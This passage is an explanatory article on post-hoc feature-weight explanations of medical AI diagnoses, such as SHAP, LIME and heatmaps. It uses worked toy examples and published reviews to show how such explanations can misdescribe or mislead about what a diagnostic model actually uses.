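# Feature-weight explanations of AI diagnoses and whether they reflect what the model uses

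## What a feature-weight explanation of a diagnosis is

A feature-weight explanation of an AI diagnosis is a set of numbers meant to show how much each piece of information about the patient contributed to the result. Software computes the numbers after the diagnostic model is trained. The clinician sees them as a bar chart, colours over a scan or highlighted words in a note. Demand for these explanations is high because many of the most accurate diagnostic models output a risk without a reason for it. Researchers disagree about how well the numbers describe what the model did with the patient's data.

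### The model as a function

A diagnostic model is a mathematical function. Its inputs are features, such as a laboratory value, the answer to a yes/no question, a word, or a region of an image. Its output is a risk, usually the probability that the patient has the disease. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called parameters, so that the outputs fit the records of past patients as closely as possible.

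Pneumonia makes a convenient example. Doctors typically diagnose it from symptoms and chest imaging together, as Sruthy and Navamani (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, note in their review of 76 studies. Most of the models they cover take chest images as input, and a growing number add laboratory results, vital signs or text from the record. Imagine a far smaller model with only two yes/no features, fever and a shadow on the chest film:

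| Fever | Shadow | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.20 |
| no | yes | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 |

This table is the whole model, and anyone can see from it that fever matters much more when there is also a shadow. But with thirty yes/no features the table would have over a billion rows, and features that take many values, such as temperature, would add even more. Developers therefore write the function as a formula, and some formulas are much easier to follow than others.

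Logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, gives each feature a fixed coefficient, adds up the features' contributions and converts the sum into a probability. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likens such models to the scoring systems clinicians already use. A decision tree is a series of questions. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reader can trace one patient's path from the first question to the final answer.

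A simple model can miss the effect of findings in combination, though. Suppose a plain logistic regression matched the first three rows of the table. Fever would multiply the odds of pneumonia by 2.25 and a shadow would multiply them by 6, whatever else was true of the patient. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the two together give odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a risk of 0.60 rather than the table's 0.90. To reach 0.90, the modeller has to suspect that the combination matters and add a term for it by hand. More complex models can learn such combinations in training, which is a large part of their appeal.

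Two kinds of complex model are most common. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic and can have millions of parameters. An engineer can print them all, but generally no single parameter stands for "shadow". A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is readable by itself, but the ensemble is not, because the same feature appears in many trees with different cut-offs and alongside different questions.

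Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in distinguishing this kind of opacity from corporate or state secrecy and from users' lack of technical training. Publishing the code would address the secrecy, and a course in machine learning would address the lack of training. But neither would make a network with millions of parameters understandable, and the people who built it can't understand it much better than the doctor who uses it.

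### Explanations that come after training

A developer who wants an explanation can use a model that is transparent by design, or keep a complex model and compute a post-hoc explanation with a separate procedure that leaves the trained model unchanged. Most choose the second option. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, mapped 371 studies and found that 305 (82.2%) used only post-hoc methods, 21 used only a transparent model, and 45 combined the two.

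A logistic regression calculates risk from its coefficients, so they describe the model accurately even if the model is wrong about the disease. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation about the model, so it can also misdescribe the model itself.

Most post-hoc methods in medicine produce feature weights, which the technical literature also calls attributions. Three common methods are LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. LIME takes its weights from a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to one patient's. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a random forest and on a neural network. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap over an image using signals from a neural network's internal layers, so it needs access to those layers.

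An explanation can also be local, about one patient's prediction, or global, about the model's behaviour over all patients. People easily confuse the two. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate both with a random forest that they trained on 1,189 heart-disease records with 11 features each. Over the whole dataset, chest pain type and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram ranked among the most important features. For one randomly chosen patient, chest pain type lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 and the slope raised it by 0.14. The global ranking shows that both features matter to the model, but not that they had opposite effects on this patient's prediction.

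The kind of explanation a clinician gets varies by field. In intensive-care sepsis models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), the usual explanation is a global ranking, which doesn't explain the prediction for an individual patient. In dental imaging, by contrast, 49 of the 61 studies that Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) explained only single predictions.

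### What the clinician sees

A bar chart is the usual display for patient records. In a small example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average patient has a risk of 10% and this patient has 15%. Age accounts for +2 percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medication for −1, which add up to the 5-point difference. A "waterfall" version of the chart starts at the average and steps up or down, bar by bar, to the patient's own prediction. Patient 22's bars sum to about −0.19, so the model predicted a risk about 19 percentage points below the average.

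For a scan, a heatmap (or saliency map) shows the weights as colours over the image. Eshkiki and colleagues reproduce one for a chest X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart. Red covers the outline of the heart, and blue marks areas of low importance. They add that clinicians still have to confirm that the red area reflects real pathology and not a spurious correlation.

A heatmap is also less specific than a bar chart because it shows a location but not which property of it mattered. Red over the heart could reflect the heart's size, the sharpness of its edge or a pacemaker lead crossing it. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the explanation, which is the map, from the interpretation, which is the clinician's judgement that the highlighted patch is, for instance, a tumour. It is easy to credit the model with the clinician's interpretation.

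For a clinical note, the display is the text itself with the influential words marked. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes this as the main approach to explaining text models and warns that the highlights may not be faithful. *TT-XAI* (2025) reports that long notes and ambiguous terms often lead to noisy or spurious weights. Part of the difficulty is that a method that scores words one at a time can highlight "fever" in a sentence that reads "no fever", leaving the reader to guess whether the model used the "no".

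### How common these explanations are, and how often anyone tests them

SHAP is the most common explanation method in the broad reviews. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) found it in 54% of 70 studies, ahead of LIME (30%), Grad-CAM (23%) and attention (20%), which shows the weights that some networks assign to parts of their input. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) found SHAP in 21 of 36 studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11.

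The choice of method depends largely on the type of data. Imaging studies mostly use heatmaps, and Grad-CAM alone accounted for 36 of the 76 method uses that Al-Hammad and colleagues counted. Studies of patient records mostly use SHAP and LIME. For clinical notes, Shiddik reports attention and SHAP. But SHAP was more common than Grad-CAM (about 36% against 21%) among the CT studies in the cancer-imaging review by Fotopoulos and colleagues, probably because many such models work from a list of tumour measurements instead of the raw image.

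These reviews included only studies that offered an explanation, so their percentages do not show how common explanations are among diagnostic models in general. Reviews without that restriction find explanations far less often. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found an explicit explanation method in 16 of 169 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found such methods in 40 of 213. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) found them in 61 of 121, but 45 of those 61 used plain importance rankings and only nine used SHAP.

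Testing is rarer still, and it requires distinguishing fidelity from plausibility. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches the way the model's output depends on its inputs. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a clinician. The distinction comes from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises them as arguing that only fidelity can be judged without human opinion. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a heatmap that highlights the hospital's tag at the edge of the film looks absurd, but it may accurately show that a bad model relies on the tag.

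Researchers often check plausibility but almost never check fidelity. In the dental review, 56 of the 61 studies looked at whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, but none tested fidelity. Aravindkumar and colleagues identify five studies that mentioned evaluating their explanations or getting feedback from clinicians, and none of the five validated fidelity systematically. In cancer imaging, 178 of the 371 studies reported no validation of the explanations. Among the 193 that did, expert or user opinion was the most common kind. Only ten used quantitative metrics, and Fotopoulos and colleagues note that most of these metrics measured the quality of the predictions, not the explanations. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (2025) found a rare exception, one study that evaluated faithfulness.

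None of this means that the explanations are wrong. It means that for most published models nobody has looked.

### Dividing up a risk of 0.90

The small pneumonia model returns 0.90 for a patient who has both a fever and a shadow. How much of that 0.90 is due to the fever, and how much to the shadow?

The model gives a risk of 0.10 to a patient with neither finding, so that part isn't credited to either one. That leaves 0.80 to divide between them. One way is to remove each finding from this patient in turn. Without the shadow, the risk would fall from 0.90 to 0.20, so the shadow is credited with 0.70. Without the fever, it would fall to 0.40, so the fever is credited with 0.50. But these add up to 1.20, which is more than the 0.80 available.

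Another way is to start from a patient with neither finding and add one at a time. Fever alone adds 0.10 and a shadow alone adds 0.30, for a total of 0.40, which is half of what needs explaining. The other 0.40 appears only when both findings are present, and nothing in the model assigns it to one or the other. Removing findings counts this shared part twice, which is why the first total was too high. Fever gets a quarter of the combined credit when findings are added and a little over 40% when they are removed. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers. Any method that returns a single weight per feature needs a rule for dividing the shared part, so the weights depend on the method.

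The weights also depend on the reference input, or baseline, which is the set of values a method substitutes when it treats features as absent. Both calculations used "no fever, no shadow" as the baseline. The choice seems obvious for yes/no findings, but blood pressure is never absent, and blacking out part of a chest film is not neutral, because air looks black on an X-ray. One method may substitute the average patient and another a blank image, which changes the weights.

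In this example, both procedures at least rank the shadow above the fever, and we can check them against the table. A real model that takes a whole film as input has no such table. A radiologist who sees red over the shadow will tend to accept the explanation, because that is where a radiologist would have looked. But even when the chart ranks the shadow first, the model may have responded to a shortcut, a cue such as the hospital tag that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease.

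## What it means for a model to use a feature

Whether a model used the hospital tag instead of the shadow depends on what "used" means. In work on feature weights, the word has at least four meanings: the output depends on the feature, the feature has predictive value, the feature is associated with the disease, or the feature belongs to a set of values that suffices for the decision. A model's feature can count as used in some of these senses and not in others. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) show how the senses differ by asking what it would mean for a feature to have zero importance.

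### Four senses of "use"

Functional dependence is a property of the trained model alone. The output depends on a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can produce different outputs. In the small pneumonia model, a patient with a shadow has a risk of 0.40 without a fever and 0.90 with one, so the output depends on fever. An importance of zero in this sense means that changing the feature's value never changes the output. A local version applies only to inputs close to one patient's. For example, a sepsis model might add 0.20 to the risk once blood lactate passes 4 mmol/L. For a patient at 1.5, small changes in lactate do not change the output, so its local importance is zero, although lactate strongly affects the output for sicker patients.

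A feature has predictive value if the best model trained without it makes larger errors, on average, than the best model trained with it. Statisticians call this comparison leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a test needs to know the test's predictive value. If it is zero, the hospital can drop the test without losing accuracy. But predictive value depends on the type of model. Suppose that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, and that the data include temperature and its squared distance from normal. The squared distance adds no information, because it can be calculated from the temperature. Yet a linear model gets worse without it, because it needs the squared distance to represent a U-shaped risk, while a random forest can learn the U from temperature alone.

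A feature is associated with a disease if the disease is more common at some values of the feature than at others. This is a fact about patients and doesn't depend on any model. Nicotine-stained fingers are associated with lung cancer whether or not a model takes them as an input. The association is zero if the disease is equally common at every value of the feature, which can happen even when the feature matters in combination with others. Suppose that half the population carries gene variant A, half independently carries variant B, and the disease strikes exactly those people who carry one variant but not both. Neither variant by itself is associated with the disease, but together they determine who has it.

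Sufficiency applies to a single patient and a decision, such as "treat" or "don't treat". *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of the patient's values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any value would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the patient's diagnosis if at least one such set includes its value, and has zero relevance if none does.

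The pneumonia model shows how far this can be from functional dependence. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 0.30, a shadow guarantees treatment with or without a fever. For a patient with both findings, the only minimal set is then the shadow alone, and fever is irrelevant even though it more than doubles the predicted risk. If the cut-off is 0.50, the same patient's minimal set contains both findings. A patient with neither finding then has two minimal sets, one for each missing finding, because the absence of either is enough to rule out treatment. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) covers the general case of decisions with several minimal explanations.

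A guarantee has to hold for every possible input, so checking a sample of patients isn't enough. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) meets this requirement for a model that detects pregnancy from three tests by converting it into a decision diagram that always gives the same answer as the model. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses the example of a model that chooses among three types of a disease from a CT result, heart rate and blood pressure, which together allow only 18 different inputs. A model that reads a whole chest film has far more possible inputs.

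Sonna and Grastien use sufficiency to audit models for what they call critical symptoms, findings that clinicians treat as enough for a positive diagnosis. For each patient with the critical finding, they first check that the model's diagnosis is positive, then search for a set of other values that would have guaranteed the same diagnosis. If one exists, they count the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning, so a model can fail the audit on a patient it diagnosed correctly.

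None of the four senses is causal. Paracetamol would lower a patient's fever and therefore the predicted risk of pneumonia, but it wouldn't treat the pneumonia. Raskutti and colleagues therefore define causal importance separately. A feature has it only if intervening on the feature changes the outcome.

### One tumour dataset, different answers

These differences appear in real data too. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular tumours using 300 molecular measurements. Its AUROC was 0.770, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen tumour of one type above a randomly chosen tumour of the other 77% of the time. They then applied twelve importance methods.

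Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin high importance. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to a feature along a path from a reference input to the patient's own values, and the predicted probability changed steeply with beta-catenin. But knockoffs, a statistical test of whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, detected no contribution from it. The pattern was reversed for one microRNA, which knockoffs gave high importance although the model's output barely changed with it on average.

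Both results may be correct. A laboratory choosing which molecule to study next would choose differently depending on the method, and the researchers couldn't tell why from a chart labelled "feature importance".

### Features that cancel noise

Suppose a blood marker rises with a disease but also with how well hydrated the patient is, and the laboratory measures hydration separately:

- marker: x1 = disease signal + hydration
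- hydration: x2 = hydration

Hydration has nothing to do with the disease. The best model is x1 − x2, the marker minus the hydration test, because subtracting hydration leaves exactly the disease signal. Suppose a patient has a signal of 2 and hydration of 3. The marker is then 5, the hydration test is 3, and the model's output is 2. With zero as the reference input for both, the marker contributes +5 and hydration contributes −3. A bar chart of these contributions makes it look as though good hydration protects against the disease.

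A feature like this, which carries no information about the disease but helps the model cancel noise in another feature, is a suppressor. Hydration has no association with the disease, but it counts as used in the other three senses. The output functionally depends on it, since raising the hydration reading from 3 to 4 while the marker stays at 5 lowers the output to 1. Hydration also has predictive value. If signal and hydration vary independently and by equal amounts, a linear model with only the marker explains half of the variation in the signal, while one that includes hydration explains all of it. And if doctors treat any score above 1 as positive, the minimal set contains both features, because neither the marker's 5 nor the hydration reading of 3 guarantees that decision alone.

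This problem arises even in a model with just two coefficients, 1 and −1, which anyone can read without a post-hoc method. The suppressor can also have the larger coefficient in magnitude. If the marker rose by three units for every unit of hydration, the best model would be x1 − 3 × x2. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed common explanation methods mathematically on a similar two-feature problem and showed that most of them give the suppressor a nonzero weight.

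In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would have to adjust for age to judge whether a reading is high. This makes age a suppressor.

They argue that a correct explanation must not mark such features if people are going to use it to check a model, make discoveries or choose treatments. At a minimum, they require a method to give a feature a nonzero weight only if the feature is associated with the disease. A doctor who sees a large weight on hydration may reject an excellent model or wrongly conclude that hydration is linked to the disease. A weight on the patient's sex doesn't show whether the model uses sex as a predictor or to remove sex-related variation from another measurement.

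They also question whether the model "uses" hydration in any ordinary sense. If the patient drinks a litre of water and hydration rises from 3 to 4, the marker rises from 5 to 6 and the output stays at 2. The output changes only if someone alters the hydration reading and holds the marker fixed, which amounts to describing a different patient with a weaker disease signal.

One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In this example the output equals the disease signal, which varies with the marker but not with hydration, so Pattern assigns hydration a score of zero.

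The model does read the hydration value. If the hydration test fails and reports 0 instead of 3, the patient's score rises from 2 to 5. An explanation that gave hydration a weight of zero would hide this from the engineers responsible for the system. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw the general distinction, although they discuss correlated features and not suppressors. Explanations that are true to the model credit only the features it reads, while explanations that are true to the data can spread credit over correlated features. They say the choice depends on the application, but that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

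The −3 describes the model correctly, and zero would be wrong. But the critics have a good point about clinical use, because a clinician usually wants to learn about the patient's disease, and the bar chart doesn't show that the −3 corrects the +5. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model reads. So the disagreement is mostly about which question an explanation should answer for a clinician.

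### A large breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

A drawback of the condition that Haufe and colleagues propose is that it would rule out any weight on the two gene variants described above, because neither is associated with the disease by itself. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that judging features one at a time isn't enough and look for a method that can credit combinations of features without crediting suppressors.

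Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and glucose follows a simple formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 (if diabetic) + random noise

Carbohydrate intake averages 60 g, with a standard deviation of 25 g, and is unrelated to diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. The best possible model then gives very different risks to two patients who both have a glucose of 130:

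| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Predicted risk at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 97 | 137 | 97% |
| 80 g | 117 | 157 | about 1% |

The model is right about both. After a small breakfast, 130 is hard to explain without diabetes, while after a large one it is only a little high.

SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory as its weights, gives strange results here. The Shapley value for carbohydrate is the average change in predicted risk from learning about breakfast before the glucose result is known and from learning about it afterwards. The first change is always zero. With glucose alone, both patients would have a predicted risk of about 18%, so learning about breakfast afterwards raises one patient's risk by 79 percentage points and lowers the other's by 17. Carbohydrate therefore gets about +40 points for the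 small breakfast and −8 for the large one, and someone who read the SHAP chart as a statement about health would conclude that they should eat a large breakfast.

Martin and Haufe's alternative changes how the calculation treats the other features. It measures what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone had set glucose to 130 artificially, rather than what breakfast reveals given that glucose was 130. An artificially set glucose level carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero credit. Knowing the breakfast still helps to interpret glucose, so it counts towards the weight of glucose instead. The two gene variants would keep their credit under this method because they do cause the disease.

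The same problem can reverse the sign of the weight given to a true risk factor. In a second simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes and also raised blood sugar directly. The new method gave high BMI a positive weight, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative one because high BMI could also explain a high blood sugar reading.

But it needs a diagram of what causes what, which researchers rarely have for a real diagnostic dataset. It also requires training two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, so the number of models grows very quickly as features are added. Martin and Haufe present it mainly as a way to show the weakness of existing methods.

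### Two near-duplicate laboratory values

Haemoglobin and haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, are measured from the same blood sample and rise and fall together. Suppose a model for internal bleeding calculates how many standard deviations each is below normal and averages the two numbers. A patient who is 2 standard deviations below normal on both gets a score of 2.

The output depends on both values, since setting either shortfall to 0 would halve the score. Both are also associated with bleeding. But neither adds much predictive value when the other is available, because a model trained without haemoglobin can rely on haematocrit and perform almost as well. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, whatever the coefficients are, refitting gives each of two near-duplicates a score close to zero, even if together they carry all the information. Dropping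 both tests because of those scores would ruin the model.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated the situation with 18 features, of which six formed three pairs of near-copies and twelve were pure noise. Methods based on functional dependence gave the near-copies high importance, but LOCO gave them so little that they were hard to tell apart from the noise. Some versions of Shapley values would instead split the credit within each pair.

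Under sufficiency, the answer depends on which combinations of values are allowed. Suppose doctors order a scan for any score above 1. If haematocrit could take any value, a haemoglobin shortfall of 2 wouldn't guarantee the scan, because a normal haematocrit would bring the average down to exactly 1. The minimal set would therefore contain both values. But hardly any patient has very low haemoglobin and a normal haematocrit, so that combination is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. If only realistic combinations count, either value alone guarantees the scan, and there are two minimal sets with one member each. Sonna and Grastien allow such restrictions, which they call background knowledge.

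Functional dependence has a similar weakness. A model that scores patients on haematocrit shortfall alone gives nearly the same score as the averaging model for every real patient, but its output doesn't depend on haemoglobin at all. The two models' scores would differ noticeably only on inputs that no patient has. So when two features are near-duplicates, "the model uses haemoglobin" can be true of one model and false of another that behaves almost identically in the clinic.

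### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity concerns how the model's output depends on its inputs. To judge a weight's fidelity, one must first turn the weight into a claim specific enough to test. "Hydration contributes −3" is too vague. A testable version is that replacing this patient's hydration reading of 3 with 0, while leaving the marker at 5, raises the score by 3. Anyone with access to the model can check this claim, and it is true. The same weight could be wrong for a different reference input. Wilming and colleagues point out that researchers define faithfulness in many ways, some tied to particular explanation methods, so two studies that both report high fidelity may have checked different claims.

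Judging whether an explanation is plausible requires a clinician's medical knowledge but not access to the model. Haufe and colleagues note that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model found a real pattern that medicine doesn't yet know about, or accept an incorrect one because it matches what they expected.

The breakfast chart is faithful but not immediately plausible. A doctor who sees 80 g of carbohydrate counted as evidence against diabetes will suspect a fault, but the model's output does fall as carbohydrate rises at a fixed glucose level. Explaining that the model is correcting the glucose reading makes the chart more plausible without changing how faithful it is.

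In an example of the opposite, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its four inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out BMI. They then calculated Shapley values in the version that is true to the data, and included BMI among the features to explain. BMI received a substantial weight because it is correlated with the model's inputs. The weight is false as a description of what the model uses, since the model has no BMI input and changing a patient's BMI value could not change its output. Few doctors would notice the error, though, because BMI is a plausible feature to see on a chart about mortality. Chen and colleagues still see a use for such weights, because they can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

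The two properties are harder to tell apart with images. Hildt describes a study by Hamza Ahmed Shad and colleagues, who trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate. LIME highlighted some of the same brain regions for each network but also some different ones. A neurologist might find all three maps plausible. The differences don't prove that any map is unfaithful, because the networks may depend on different regions. To find out, someone would have to alter those regions in the scans and record how each network's output changes.

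## Weights from a local surrogate model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) automates this kind of test for one patient at a time. It alters the patient's features thousands of times, records the model's output each time, and summarizes the results as a short list of weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

### The procedure

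For each patient, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the patient, each with a random selection of features switched off or replaced.
2. It runs the diagnostic model on every copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight that depends on how close the copy is to the real patient.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted copies. This is the surrogate.
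5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the feature weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the diagnostic model f near the patient x. It adds up the squared errors over all the altered copies z:

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the risk the diagnostic model predicts for a copy, and g(z′) is the risk the surrogate predicts. The surrogate's input, z′, is a row of ones and zeros that records which features still match the patient. The weight πx(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the patient grows, and the neighbourhood width σ controls how quickly it shrinks.

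Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with up to K features and to infinity for larger ones, which limits the explanation to K features. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to pick the features and then recalculates their weights by least squares.

For an image, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and each copy has some patches greyed out. For a clinical note, the features are words, and each copy leaves some out. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, for example, blanked out words in 5,000 to 10,000 copies of a text and kept the five or ten words with the largest weights. The presence or absence of such features cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues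 mention a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. A chest-film model that responded to the overall exposure would raise the same difficulty.

Numerical features need an extra step because they can't be switched off. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) mathematically analyses how the standard software handles them. The software divides each numerical feature into four ranges with roughly equal numbers of training patients. Each copy gets a random range for every feature and a random value within that range. A feature counts as unchanged if the copy's value is in the same range as the patient's.

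These ranges can make the weights misleading. The sepsis model adds 0.20 to the risk once lactate passes 4 mmol/L. If LIME's top range starts at 3 and half of the sampled values in that range exceed 4, lactate gets a weight of +0.10 for every patient in the range. That is too low for a patient at 5 and too high for a patient at 3.2, whose lactate added nothing to the risk. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights depend only on the ranges the patient falls into, and they find similar artefacts in explanations of decision trees.

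Padmanabhan and colleagues ran LIME on Patient 22, the heart-disease patient whose SHAP weights appeared earlier. The flat slope on the electrocardiogram got +0.19 and the absence of angina during exercise got −0.13. Chest pain type, which had the largest negative SHAP weight, got only −0.02. LIME's weights don't have to add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average, so a reader can't check them by summing them.

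### One patient at several widths

The pneumonia model has only four possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. The patient has both findings and a predicted risk of 0.90. If the four cases count equally, the best linear surrogate gives fever 0.30 and the shadow 0.50. Now suppose that switching off a finding halves a case's weight. The patient then counts 1, each case with one finding counts 0.5, the case with neither counts 0.25, and both coefficients rise:

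| Weight of a case after switching off one finding | Fever | Shadow | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| one half | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| one tenth | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| close to zero | 0.50 | 0.70 | close to 1 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with the cases weighted as in the fit. In the standard software's formula, a width of about 0.85 halves the weight of a case at a distance of 1, and a width of about 0.47 reduces it to one tenth.

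The coefficients rise because the surrogate has only one coefficient per finding and no separate term for the shared 0.40 of risk. With equal weights, each finding gets half of the 0.40. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the patient alone, each finding's share approaches the whole 0.40, and the coefficients approach 0.50 and 0.70, the values obtained by removing each finding in turn. Every row is correct for its width, but a clinician who saw fever at 0.30 one day and 0.50 the next could not tell that only a software setting had changed.

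If the model simply added up its findings, the width would make no difference here. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that explanations of linear text models barely changed with a larger width. But people mostly want LIME for nonlinear models, and there is no agreed way to set the width for those. *Green LIME* (2025) advises a small width where the model's output curves sharply, but adds that choosing one is difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the model is unknown. The shape is usually unknown when someone needs an explanation. Tuning doesn't solve the problem because it would require knowing the true local importance, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out is unknown in real applications.

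A bad width can rescale the bars. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), it can also accidentally set an influential feature's weight to zero, removing the feature from the explanation.

### What surrogate fit leaves open

Developers can check a surrogate's fit, meaning how closely its outputs match the model's on chosen inputs. Many papers call this fidelity, although it compares only outputs. Every surrogate in the table has an R² of at least 0.89, but fever's weight ranges from 0.30 to 0.50 across them.

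The surrogate's fit also depends on where it is measured. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) used an artificial problem with two features and 50 cases close to the model's decision boundary. Burger fitted a surrogate around each case and compared it with the model on fresh samples. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case itself, a typical error of 33 percentage points. Only 4.3% of the samples lay that close, so their larger errors had little effect on the overall average.

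A LIME surrogate can closely match a model's predicted probabilities and still often give a different diagnosis. *Explainability in action* reports LIME's fit on four healthcare datasets, with scores between 0.79 and 0.89 for agreement in predicted probability. For diabetic retinopathy the score was 0.83, yet the surrogate and the model gave the same yes/no answer in only 54% of cases. This can happen when many patients are near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a surrogate that returns 0.48 where the model returns 0.52 gives the opposite diagnosis.

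Even an excellent fit doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't take race as an input. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model. Similarly, a surrogate that used haemoglobin could imitate a diagnostic model that uses only haematocrit.

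Burger found a milder form of this with LIME's own fitting procedure on census records. Shuffling the values of each feature among the sampled people left the surrogate's error on real people almost unchanged (0.0066 against 0.0064), but changed the top-ranked feature in 20% of the explanations. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, likewise finds that models can agree in their predictions but differ in their feature weights.

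A surrogate may also miss the most valuable part of the model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some fit closely but captured none of the extra accuracy that made the network better than a simple model. In the pneumonia model, the valuable part is the extra risk from the two findings together, which a linear surrogate leaves out.

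LIME's inventors tested whether it finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and limited the models to at most ten words for any one prediction so that they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them on average. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. These results are good evidence that LIME can expose a crude fault, but weaker evidence that it gets the size or order of the weights right in a model with many interacting laboratory values.

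### Impossible patients and random samples

LIME's standard software changes each numerical feature independently, so it produces combinations that no patient has. Burger measured how often this kind of sampling produces unusual combinations in a breast-cancer dataset where mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Independent random changes to these two features produced unusual combinations 66% of the time, by a standard that would flag about 10% of real cases. Changes that preserved the correlation did so 12% of the time. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the rate was about 7% with both methods.

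Sampling methods that preserve correlations can still produce impossible values. In census records, where most people have no capital gains or losses, both methods produced a negative amount in about 73% of samples. A medical feature that is usually zero, such as units of blood transfused, would cause the same problem with that kind of sampling. The rate depends heavily on the features. With a different set of six features, LIME's sampler produced a physically impossible value in only 0.2% of samples, although 36% of its samples were unusual.

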